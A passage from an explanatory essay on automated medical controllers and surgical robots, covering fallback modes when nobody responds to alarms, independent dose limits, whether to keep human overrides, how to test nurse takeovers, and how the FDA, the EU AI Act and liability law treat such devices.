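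The stop control also has to work when the software fails. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* lists software faults that can make a robot oscillate or move unexpectedly. If the stop command passes through the faulty software, it may never reach the motors. A separate circuit that cuts motor power and applies the brakes avoids this. It should also cut the current to the instruments, because the da Vinci petition includes a report of an instrument that stayed live after a shutdown. Releasing the stop button should not restart the robot, because the person who pressed it may still have their hands in the way.

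## Designing what the machine does when nobody takes over

If nobody answers an alarm, the machine still has to do something. Stopping is often unsafe because the patient may depend on the machine. A newborn under anaesthesia can run short of oxygen about a minute and a half after a ventilator stops, and losing a heart pump or a drug infusion can be just as dangerous.

Engineers therefore look for a safe state, a condition in which the machine can remain without adding harm until someone acts. A robot holding a camera has one, since it can keep still for hours. A pump delivering norepinephrine may have no condition that stays safe for more than a few minutes. The designer then has to estimate how long each fallback mode stays safe and compare that with both typical and slow response times. A quarter of the nurses' responses filmed in children's intensive care in Philadelphia took more than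 14.4 minutes, so a fallback mode that was safe for only five minutes would stop being safe before many of those nurses arrived.

### Six fallback modes

| Fallback mode | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The patient can do without the machine for a while, as with a camera holder | The patient depends on the treatment |
| Hold the last output | The signal drops out briefly in a stable patient | The patient changes, or the last output was already wrong |
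| Return to a preset | A known setting is safe for hours, such as a pacemaker's fixed rate | The preset no longer matches the patient's needs |
| Switch to a simpler controller | A second, separate sensor still works | Both controllers depend on the part that failed |
| Finish to a safe point | The action is short and worse half done, such as a stitch | The action itself is the mistake |
| Refuse to start without a qualified person | The treatment can wait, or staff can give it another way | The person leaves later, or nobody qualified is available in an emergency |

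The choice of fallback depends on the patient and the setting as well as the device. The FDA's 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, notes that a safe response for one group of patients may not be safe for another. A fallback mode also begins only after the device detects a fault, so a sensor that freezes at a plausible value may never trigger it.

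### A blood-pressure drug in each mode

Suppose the patient on norepinephrine would have a mean pressure of 45 mmHg without the drug. Each mL/h adds 0.5 mmHg, and the pump is running at 40 mL/h, so the pressure is 65 mmHg. Real patients don't respond so evenly, but the figures allow a comparison. Then the arterial sensor fails, and the software detects the failure.

If the pump stops, the pressure falls as the body removes the drug. The prescribing information, Pfizer's *(norepinephrine bitartrate injection, USP)*, also gives the average half-life of 2.4 minutes mentioned earlier, so the share left after six minutes is

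0.5^(6 ÷ 2.4) = 0.18,

or 18 percent. The half-life varies, however. Freebairn and Hollander (2019), in *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors*, cite a range of 2 to 6.8 minutes. At the short end, one eighth of the drug would remain after six minutes, and at the long end more than half.

If the drug's effect fades as fast as its level in the blood, an average patient's pressure will reach 55 mmHg after one half-life, or 2.4 minutes. The median response time for nurses in the Philadelphia unit was longer, at 3.3 minutes. The pressure may fall even faster, because Pfizer says the drug stops raising blood pressure within one to two minutes of the end of an infusion. Pfizer warns that a sudden stop can cause marked hypotension, and advises staff to reduce the rate gradually while giving fluids.

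Even a brief interruption may matter. In *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*, Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015) studied 411 syringe changes in 50 patients with shock. After 12.4 percent of manual changes and 5.5 percent of automatic ones, blood pressure fell by at least 20 percent within 15 minutes. Some of these drops would probably have happened anyway. The comparison was also not fully randomised, because the last patients to join all went into the automatic group. Falls below 50 mmHg were about equally common with both methods. According to *Predictors of haemodynamic instability during the changeover of norepinephrine infusion pumps*, nobody knows whether these swings affect patients' outcomes.

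Holding the dose at 40 millilitres per hour keeps the pressure at 65 only while the patient is stable. If the patient starts to bleed, the pressure falls and the pump does not respond. The last dose may also be wrong, because a frozen reading can make the pump raise the dose before the software detects the fault. The pump should therefore hold the last dose it calculated from a trustworthy reading. It also cannot hold a dose indefinitely, since a 50-millilitre syringe running at 40 millilitres per hour is empty after 75 minutes.

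A preset doesn't depend on the last few readings, but it may be hours out of date. Suppose the nurse programmed 20 millilitres per hour in the evening and the patient's needs have since doubled. Switching to the preset halves the dose, and the pressure falls towards 55 mmHg. The table gives the pressure six minutes after the switch in a stable patient, one whose underlying pressure has dropped by 10 mmHg, and one whose has risen by 15 mmHg.

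| Fallback mode | Stable patient | Patient who is bleeding | Patient who has recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 49 mmHg | 39 mmHg | 64 mmHg |
| Hold at 40 ml/h | 65 mmHg | 55 mmHg | 80 mmHg |
| Preset of 20 ml/h | 57 mmHg | 47 mmHg | 72 mmHg |

Stopping works best for the patient who has recovered and worst for the other two. Without a pressure reading, the machine can't distinguish between them. A designer can make the preset safer by having the machine update it about every half hour from recent reliable doses, within limits a clinician sets, and move to it gradually.

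A simpler controller can at least respond to the patient if it has its own sensor. Felippe and colleagues consider an arm cuff suitable as a backup if the dose changes only in small steps, a missed reading sets off an alarm, and two failed readings in a row send the clinician a message. If the backup can change the dose by 10 percent at a time, it needs five steps to raise the pump from 40 to 60 millilitres per hour and make up for the bleeding patient's 10 mmHg drop. At one step a minute, it would finish in about five minutes. But the drug takes three to five minutes to work, so the controller would keep raising the dose before the earlier steps had taken effect, and the pressure could overshoot. A step every five minutes reduces that risk but takes about 25 minutes.

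In a clinical trial by Merouani, Guignard and colleagues (2008), *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, the controller used a slightly longer interval, changing the dose every seven minutes. It used the median of 42 blood pressure readings so that a few false readings would have little effect. The researchers later estimated that the pressure peaked about 15 minutes after the dose did, and suggested using that interval in future studies. The filtering may have caused part of this delay.

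Unlike a drug infusion, a syringe change has a natural end point. If the sensor fails during a change, the pump should finish it before holding the dose, because otherwise the flow may stop.

The pump can refuse to start only its automatic mode, since the patient still needs the drug. The FDA's guidance uses the term "entrance criteria" for the information a device needs before automatic operation begins, and a manufacturer could include among these a nurse's confirmation that someone is free to supervise. But a nurse who is free at eight in the evening may be resuscitating another patient at midnight. If the pump left automatic mode whenever the nurse walked away, the patient would lose automatic control when nobody was there to take over.

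A reasonable design uses several of these modes in sequence. The pump holds the last trustworthy dose for a minute or two while the alarm sounds and the arm cuff inflates. If the cuff gives a reading, the simpler controller takes over and adjusts the dose in small steps. If the cuff fails twice, the pump moves slowly to a recent average dose and stays there, and the system calls for help from outside the unit.

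### Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode

Insulin pumps provide far more experience of fallback modes, because thousands of people use them at home. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* identifies Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, launched in 2016, as the first commercial pump that adjusted background insulin automatically while the user still entered meals. Users had to prick a finger to calibrate its glucose sensor every 12 hours and whenever the pump prompted them, according to *Current Diabetes Technology*. Automatic mode could end after a missed calibration, a lost sensor signal, very high glucose, or a long period at the controller's highest or lowest dose. The user then had to manage the pump manually until automatic mode could resume.

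This happened often. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents left Medtronic's automatic mode 8.4 times a week during the first two weeks and 4.2 times a week by the third month.

Many users gave up on automatic mode. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* followed 71 children who started using an automatic system. They spent 78 percent of the time in automatic mode at four weeks but only 63 percent at six months. Six children stopped using it within six months, and four more stopped later. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that up to a third of users of one first-generation system gave up its automatic mode within three to six months. Their reasons included an unexpectedly heavy workload, frustration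 with the technology, and trouble with supplies and payment, so frequent exits from automatic mode can explain only part of why users gave it up. A fallback mode that is safe each time can still do harm if it starts so often that people abandon automatic control, because they then lose its benefits on all the nights when it would have worked normally.

Later systems leave automatic mode much less often. In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of the successor's software, participants had 1.2 exits a week and spent more than 94 percent of the time in automatic mode. The main causes were users switching automatic mode off (0.3 a week), a missed calibration (0.3) and an expired sensor (0.2). Before the last two kinds of exit, the pump spent some time in "Safe Basal", a temporary stage in which it delivers a cautious fixed dose until the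 user deals with the problem. About a quarter of exits happened at night.

*Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, which covers 4,120 users of the 670G's successor, reports an average of 0.9 exits a week, 0.4 started by the system and 0.5 by users. These users are not directly comparable with children in their first weeks on a pump, but *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a direct comparison of the two systems in adolescents and young adults. The newer system gave fewer alerts and kept glucose in range for longer, while time at low levels was similar. A newer sensor also makes fingerprick calibration unnecessary, which removes one of the main causes of exits.

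Even at 0.4 system-initiated exits per user per week, the 4,120 users would together have about 1,650 every week. If a quarter came at night, as in the trial, more than 400 would happen while most users were asleep.

Some protection can continue after automatic mode ends. An FDA clearance letter of February 2026, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a simpler Medtronic program that works in manual mode. When glucose is low or likely to become low, the program stops insulin for 30 minutes to two hours, then restarts it. The restart matters because someone with type 1 diabetes who goes many hours without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

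In the trial protocol *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, the insulin pump returns to its preprogrammed dose within 30 minutes if the sensor signal is lost or the phone running the controller is out of range. If only the link between the controller and the pump fails, a separate function in the pump can still stop insulin when glucose is low. That function also depends on the glucose sensor, so when the sensor fails, the user receives the preprogrammed dose without automatic protection against low glucose.

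A preset suits insulin better than norepinephrine. The user and the clinic can adjust the background insulin dose over weeks of readings, and the need for it usually changes slowly overnight. A patient in intensive care, however, may need twice as much norepinephrine within an hour. The insulin preset is least reliable on unusual nights, such as after hard exercise, when the body needs less insulin.

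### Limits that work without the controller

Independent safety layers are parts of a system that restrict the controller or shut it off, and keep working when the controller fails. Some protect the patient even when no person or software has detected a fault. For instance, a maximum dose built into the pump limits the harm from a frozen sensor.

A second safety layer helps more when its failures are independent of the first layer's. Suppose a controller gives a dangerous command on one night in 1,000, and a separate dose limit misses one such command in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous dose reaches the patient on one night in 100,000. If one in 20 of the controller's faults also disables the limit, perhaps because both run on the same processor, this happens on about one night in 17,000.

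Felippe and colleagues recommend a watchdog, a timer that the controller has to keep resetting. If the controller crashes, the resets stop and the pump enters its fallback mode. A controller that sends a message every five seconds might be allowed to miss three, so the pump would react within about 15 seconds. But a watchdog can't detect a frozen sensor, because the controller keeps resetting the timer while it works from a false reading. Comparing the arterial catheter with an arm cuff can reveal that fault. A disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which, so Felippe and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement should lead to a review by a clinician or a switch to manual mode.

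Limiting how fast the machine can change a dose gives staff more time. In the septic shock trial, the controller could change the dose by at most 20 percent every seven minutes. At all but the lowest doses, a change of more than 40 percent, which two full steps in a row would produce, set off an alarm and needed a clinician's approval. If the reading was stuck too low, the controller could raise the pump rate from 30 millilitres per hour to no more than 42 in two steps without approval. The simple formula described at the beginning would have raised it straight to 60 if the reading was 10 percent too low.

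As Merouani and colleagues describe it, the rule might still allow a series of slightly smaller steps. Four increases of 15 percent would raise the dose by 75 percent in 28 minutes. A limit on the total change within an hour would prevent this. Any such limit also restricts the controller when the patient needs much more of the drug, so the system should call a clinician when it reaches the limit.

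When the machine reaches its norepinephrine limit, the clinician should look for a cause before approving more. Pfizer warns that in a patient who has lost a lot of blood, norepinephrine can reduce blood flow to the organs even though the blood pressure looks normal. Raising the limit automatically would remove one of the few signs that something other than the dose is wrong.

Surgical robots can have limits on speed, force and position, such as the joint limit that halted the robot in the rabbit experiment. A forbidden zone around a blood vessel is harder to enforce because it depends on locating the vessel. If the zone comes from a scan taken before the operation and the surgeon has since moved the tissue, the zone may no longer cover the vessel, and the robot may cut it. A force limit doesn't depend on the vessel's location, but a sharp blade can cut a vessel with very little force.

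### Three days of automated life support

In *Fully automated life support*, Klingert, Peter and colleagues (2018) tested five automatic controllers that staff were not allowed to adjust. The controllers managed fluids, blood sugar, calcium, blood acidity and exhaled carbon dioxide in three healthy pigs, each kept under anaesthesia for 72 hours. They controlled carbon dioxide by changing the ventilator's breathing rate. No one had to intervene in them. Sugar and carbon dioxide were in the normal range in 98 percent of measurements, a measure of acidity in 89 percent and calcium in 73 percent. Autopsies found no organ damage.

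The experiment did not allow anyone to adjust the controllers, but staff still turned the pigs on a fixed schedule and cleared mucus from their airways after each turn. Three of the five controllers also relied on blood samples that someone had to take every two hours, and without these they would have had no data to act on. The anaesthetic ran at a fixed rate, and the system did not control any drug for blood pressure.

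The results also show how routine care can affect a controller. To decide whether a pig needed fluid, the system briefly raised the pressure in its lungs and measured the effect on its blood pressure. This test indicated a need for much more fluid when the pigs lay on their backs than on their sides, so the controller may have been responding partly to posture. After each positive test, the system gave 2 millilitres of fluid per kilogram and tested again 15 minutes later. In a 52-kilogram pig, repeated false positives would lead it to give about 400 millilitres an hour, or more than three litres in eight hours, unless a separate limit stopped it.

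Three successes out of three could still occur with a true failure rate of nearly two in three, and these animals were not ill. Klingert and colleagues think the controllers might do much worse in sick patients. They still see a role for human supervisors, especially when a patient's condition changes quickly or the equipment fails.

### The case for removing the override

Forbidding adjustments in the pig study let the researchers watch the controllers interact. On a ward, the best reason to remove an override would be that people make outcomes worse by using it. Some evidence suggests they do. Automatic control keeps blood pressure in range for longer than manual control, and clinicians who reject a machine's advice are often mistaken. If clinicians also arrive too late to correct the machine's real errors, the override adds risk and has little benefit.

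As with rejected advice, whether to keep the override depends on how often people use it well and how much harm each use prevents or causes. Suppose that in 1,000 nights, nurses needlessly override a working controller 20 times and rescue one patient from a failing controller. The override is worth keeping if the rescue prevents more than 20 times as much harm as a needless override causes. It is easily worth keeping if the rescue prevents a death and a needless override causes half an hour of slightly low blood pressure. It may not be if some of the needless overrides stop the drug in patients who depend on it.

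Nobody has good figures for this calculation. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues combined six trials in which a total of 106 patients received automatic control, so a fault that affects one patient in 1,000 would have had only about a 10 percent chance of appearing. Their estimate for major adverse events is compatible with anything from an 85 percent reduction to more than a threefold increase. Felippe and colleagues report that researchers often describe overrides and takeover delays without counting them.

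The trials also tested systems that people could override. In the septic shock trial, doctors could interrupt the computer at any time, and one of the researchers was always on call. The results therefore apply to automatic control with a human backup, and provide little evidence about how patients would have done without one. Avital, Snider and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, point out that a manufacturer can make a system fully automatic by removing the step in which a clinician approves each change. This takes little engineering, but evidence from the supervised version may no longer apply.

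The most serious objection to removing an override is that designers can build limits only against problems they have foreseen, whereas a nurse may see that a tube has come loose or that blood is soaking through a dressing. This objection holds only if someone is there to notice the problem and has time to act. It is therefore a good reason to keep an override in a staffed intensive care unit, but a weak reason to keep one for an implanted defibrillator's decision to shock, which people can rarely correct in time.

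Patients also have a right to refuse or stop treatment. Most patients on norepinephrine are too ill to exercise that right themselves. In the septic shock trial, relatives or other representatives gave written consent, and once patients were well enough, the researchers asked them for permission to use their data. Respecting a refusal requires some way to switch the machine off, but it doesn't have to work within a second. A cardiologist can turn off a defibrillator's shocks at the patient's request during a planned visit. People with insulin pumps have a stronger claim to an immediate override, because they manage their own treatment and may know about a meal or a run that the controller can't detect.

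Accountability is harder to settle. Without an override, a nurse can hardly be responsible for a dose that the machine set, so more of the responsibility falls on the manufacturer and the hospital that installed the machine. An override that nobody could have used in time doesn't give the nurse any real control, and it may lead others to blame the nurse for the machine's error. This weakens the argument, which some make, that a person should stay in charge so that someone is accountable. People can still be responsible for the aim of the treatment when they no longer control each dose. None of the ten fluid systems that Avital and colleagues reviewed set its own target.

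The evidence is too thin to justify removing the override for norepinephrine altogether, but a designer can change the part most likely to do harm. In the worked example, stopping the drug lowered the patient's blood pressure to 55 in 2.4 minutes. The first press of the "Stop drug" button could therefore reduce the dose gradually and sound an alarm. A nurse who can see that the pressure is dangerously high could then press it again to stop the infusion at once. "Manual dosing" would still need only one press, because it leaves the drug running.

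## Testing a takeover, and what regulators and courts ask

Even if a designer calculates that a nurse has time to press "Stop drug", only a test can show how often nurses press it in time. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an automatic drug controller. A manufacturer that relies on the takeover to keep patients safe therefore has to run one, and regulators and courts may later want to see the results.

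### Ordinary nurses and an unannounced fault

Suppose a manufacturer wants to know whether nurses can cope with a frozen pressure sensor. It sets up two simulated patients in an empty corner of an intensive care unit. It recruits nurses from the ordinary rota, including night staff and people who have only just learned to use the controller, because keen volunteers and the company's own trainers would probably do better than the average nurse. Participants get the same training as a customer's staff and have normal work to do, such as preparing drugs and answering the phone.

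The controller works perfectly for an hour or more. Then, in most sessions, the test team freezes the sensor without telling the nurse. In some of these sessions the software detects the fault and sounds an alarm, while in others the reading freezes at a plausible value and no alarm sounds. A few sessions contain no fault, so nurses can't assume one is coming. The surprise matters because the airline pilots described earlier handled familiar emergencies well only when they came in the usual way.

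The team has to define success before the test starts. A nurse succeeds only if the correct action takes effect within the time available, so the team measures the time from when the sensor freezes until the patient's pressure is safe again. In a simulation, a computer model of the patient simulates the last few minutes, while the drug takes effect. A nurse who reacts quickly but sets the wrong rate fails, as does one who never notices the fault or whose mistake the controller silently corrects.

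Leaving out the people who never respond can make a poor design look good. Suppose that in 100 sessions with a fault, 12 nurses do not respond and 3 of the other 88 act too late. A report on response times alone would show a failure rate of 3.4 percent (3 of 88), when the real rate is 15 percent (15 of 100).

In some sessions, nurses should also adjust the drug by hand throughout. Nurses sometimes miss a false reading even without automation, and the manufacturer needs to know whether they miss more with the controller.

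### How many takeovers to test

Suppose takeovers really fail 1 percent of the time. The chance that *n* independent takeovers all succeed is then 0.99ⁿ. After 100 takeovers it is still 37 percent, so a clean record of 100 proves little. It first drops below 5 percent at 299. A team that sees 299 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent. For any other failure rate *p*, the number of trials is

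*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

If one takeover fails, the team needs more trials to support the same claim. The team must decide before testing how many failures to allow, because adding trials after each failure until the result looks good would make the stated confidence level wrong.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
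| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A failure rate of 1 percent may still be too high, since a unit with 200 handovers a year would have about two failures a year. Few manufacturers could stage the 2,995 takeovers needed to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. If a failed takeover could kill the patient, the fallback mode has to provide most of the protection, because no practical test before sale can show that people will take over reliably enough.

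A good design can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one takeover in 200, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of 299 successes in a row. A design that fails once in 1,000 takeovers would still pass only about three times in four. A manufacturer that expects an occasional failure should plan for a larger test.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, and repeated trials with the same nurse are not. Suppose 30 nurses face ten faults each. If results from the same nurse are even weakly correlated (0.1), the 300 trials carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 1.9 percent. Nurses also come to expect a fault after the first one, and they may improve with practice. The Dresden surgical teams nearly halved their time to the first chest compression by their third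 attempt. The most convincing test would therefore give 299 nurses one fault each.

Manufacturers usually test far fewer people. In its 2016 general guidance on human factors, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent, so the test can't show that a takeover is reliable. The agency mainly wants these tests to uncover design flaws, and watching 15 people closely can reveal problems such as a confusing button.

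### What simulation can replace

A manufacturer can do some of the testing without people. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop controllers, the FDA describes virtual testing, in which the patient, sensor, controller and pump are all computer models, and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects the real device to a simulated patient. A team can freeze the sensor reading thousands of times, at different doses and in simulated patients who respond differently to the drug, to find the combinations that leave clinicians the least time to take over. A clinical trial could not cover as many combinations. The results depend on how accurate the patient model is, so the agency recommends checking the model's predictions against data that the developers did not use to build it.

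These tests estimate the time available. To measure the time clinicians need, the team has to involve them. But a nurse in a simulated unit knows that somebody is watching, and an hour in a simulator can't reproduce months of needless alarms or months in which a controller has never failed. The FDA accepts that errors caused by automation may not be predictable, and that some tests may therefore have to take place during actual use.

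Because it would be unethical to freeze the sensor of a patient who depends on norepinephrine, the team can test takeovers through unannounced drills with a manikin in an empty bed on a working ward, provided that extra staff cover the real patients. It can also study unplanned handovers. The FDA recommends that manufacturers record how users respond to faults during clinical studies, and that the device log every change of mode and count how often clinicians intervene.

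After a device goes on sale, twenty units with 200 handovers each per year would produce 4,000 real handovers, enough to detect failures that no test before sale could have found. This works only if somebody reviews the logs and judges whether each takeover succeeded. The first patients also bear the risk of any failures not yet detected.

### What the FDA asks of controllers and robots

The 2023 guidance comes close to asking for a test like the one above. If a fallback mode depends on a person, the FDA wants the manufacturer to consider how fast that person can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and then to verify that users can carry out the expected tasks. If the instructions tell the user to recognise a dangerous situation and step in, that warning is not enough on its own, and the manufacturer should also submit test results showing that relying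 on the user is an adequate safeguard.

The guidance only makes recommendations, which are not legally binding, so a manufacturer may propose another way to show that its device is safe. It also sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of takeovers, so it does not rule out a test of only 15 nurses. It is less useful to designers of implanted defibrillators, because the agency warns that implants may raise issues the guidance does not cover.

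Kelly reports that the FDA's September 2026 draft on surgical robots also covers delay in the system, labelling and training. Kelly does not list handover, though it could come under several of these subjects. Industry and patient groups have asked the agency to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The answer on simulation will affect takeover tests, because a test on a manikin can measure how fast staff undock a robot but not whether they would tear tissue. Guidance on AI and surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

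The FDA is still exploring the questions raised by robots that act by themselves. It scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots for 2 and 3 December 2026. The workshop aims to learn from the experience of manufacturers, clinicians and patients, according to the event page, FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), so it is unlikely to lead to rules soon. The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems so far, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*.

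### Grading risk by independence and severity

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The paper grades risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* names four levels of independence. The first two examples in the table come from that summary. The other two are analogies, since neither device needs generative AI.

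| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A risk score for a future heart problem |
| Informational, action-directing | Strongly worded advice to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | A norepinephrine controller with a nurse on the unit |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | An implanted defibrillator |

Neither axis measures how long a person has to intervene. In the earlier example, a surgical robot's instrument reaches a blood vessel in half a second. The robot would count as supervised if a surgeon were watching, but in effect it is autonomous. The FDA could fix this by classifying a function as supervised only if the manufacturer has shown that the supervisor can act in time.

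*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the FDA is asking whether systems that carry out several steps on their own need extra scrutiny because people have fewer chances to review them. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the two axes as a useful starting point that leaves many questions open.

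The paper also suggests testing such devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, with set tasks followed by confirmation in clinical use. One way to confirm performance is shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working hospital but has no effect on care. For a controller, this could show how often it would have called for help and how much warning it would have given, but not whether anyone would have taken over successfully, because nobody has to take over during the test.

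Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This approach suits rare takeover failures, which only thousands of real handovers can reveal, but it is reasonable only if the fallback mode protects the first patients. The public could comment on the paper until 19 October 2026. The paper is not binding, and Arnold & Porter note that the FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out these ideas.

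### Advice that comes too late to check

Some emergency software only gives advice, for example by warning a doctor that a patient may have a heart attack within a day. In 2016 the US Congress exempted advisory software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. A closed-loop controller never qualifies because it analyses a continuous signal from the body, which the first criterion excludes.

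In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The software is therefore a medical device and stays under the agency's oversight. In one pair of examples, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that estimates the risk of death or complications 90 days after a lung transplant, but it does for one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours. The boundary must lie between those two periods, both of which are far longer than the time available in most takeovers.

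Software for time-critical decisions is still a device under the January revision, which changed less than it first seemed to. In the 2022 version, the agency said such software failed the third criterion for exemption, which requires software to support a clinician's judgement. Critics objected that Congress had written nothing about time into the criteria, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency then removed the time limit from its discussion of the third criterion but kept a time test under the fourth, and software must meet all four criteria to be exempt.

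Lawyers disagreed at first about where the time test now belonged. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it as spread across the third and fourth criteria, and the National Law Review points to at least one passage that still applies it to the third. FDA officials settled the question at a town hall in March, explaining that time now counts only under the fourth criterion (transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

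The revision did relax a different rule. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet all the other criteria, so software that gives emergency advice does not benefit.

The agency justifies its time test partly by arguing that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The evidence for this is mixed, as the pathology experiment with a countdown showed. Cooley also considers the FDA's evidence thin, and objects that doctors routinely make time-sensitive decisions. Both objections are fair, but the time test doesn't depend on the claim about bias, because a doctor with 20 seconds to decide can't review the basis of a recommendation, however sceptical they are.

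### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. It classifies AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body has to assess before sale. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably does not cover a controller that uses the simple norepinephrine formula. It would cover a controller that had learned its dosing from patient data.

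Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it,
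- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires the hospital to give this job to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Medical devices do not have to comply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these requirements would not apply directly. For now, manufacturers follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires them to first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training.

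No court appears to have decided whether a stop button satisfies Article 14 if nobody has time to press it. A manufacturer could argue that it does, because the law lists the ability to interrupt the system, the button provides that ability, and the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow for devices that act quickly.

The stronger reading of the law is that a stop button or pedal alone is not enough. Oversight has to be effective, and its stated purpose is to prevent or reduce harm. A surgeon who needs 2.7 seconds to stop an instrument but has only half a second cannot prevent the harm with a pedal. If the pedal alone satisfied the law, a manufacturer could comply by fitting a control it knew was useless.

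But Article 14 should not be read to require that a person be able to stop every action. That would bar implanted defibrillators from using AI to recognise heart rhythms, even though they save lives because they don't wait for a person. A cardiologist still oversees the defibrillator by setting its limits and reviewing the recorded shocks, and can switch the shocks off. A court could reasonably accept this oversight as proportionate if the manufacturer showed that the device was safe without anyone intervening in the moment. It should be less willing to accept the same argument for the surgical robot, because the manufacturer could slow the instrument near a blood vessel and give the surgeon a real chance to stop it.

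Reaching a safe state is also difficult, because halting the pump can leave a patient who depends on norepinephrine with dangerously low blood pressure. The "Manual dosing" button fits the law better if a separate dose limit has kept the current rate safe.

### Who is liable when nobody could have intervened

Suppose the sensor freezes without an alarm, the pump raises the dose to its maximum, and the patient has a stroke four minutes later. The nurse is with another patient and arrives after six minutes. The patient's family could make a claim against the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer.

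A claim against the nurse should usually fail. In most legal systems, the family would have to show that the nurse fell below the standard of a reasonable nurse and that this caused the injury. If a careful nurse would also have arrived too late, the nurse's delay did not cause the stroke. A time budget based on real response times is useful evidence for the defence. Clinicians can still be liable for what they controlled, such as starting the device in an unsuitable patient or silencing an alarm without going to the bed.

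Hospitals are liable for their employees' negligence and often for their own. A hospital that buys a controller knowing that a nurse must be able to take over within two minutes, and then gives each nurse three patients in separate rooms, has made a timely takeover impossible. To staff a unit properly, the hospital needs to know what the device requires of its staff. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington State ruled that the manufacturer of the da Vinci robot had to warn the hospital about the device's dangers, and that warning the surgeon was not enough.

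The manufacturer is the most obvious defendant when a design relies on an intervention that people can't make. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A warning generally does not excuse a manufacturer that could have removed the danger at reasonable cost. A dose limit or a second sensor would be clear alternative designs.

American patients may have no such claim if the device went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, as implanted defibrillators do. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of these devices, though patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules. A patient whose defibrillator fails to shock when nobody can step in may therefore find that neither the doctor nor the manufacturer is liable.

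The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen patients' position. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product stays fully liable to the injured person even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm, so it could not reduce the family's compensation by pointing out that the nurse was slow. A court can also presume the product was defective if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, which gives manufacturers a good reason to keep complete logs.

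Even where the law protects clinicians, people may blame them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the technology's reputation. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Early accounts of both stressed human error, but confusing displays and poor preparation for a sudden handover also contributed.

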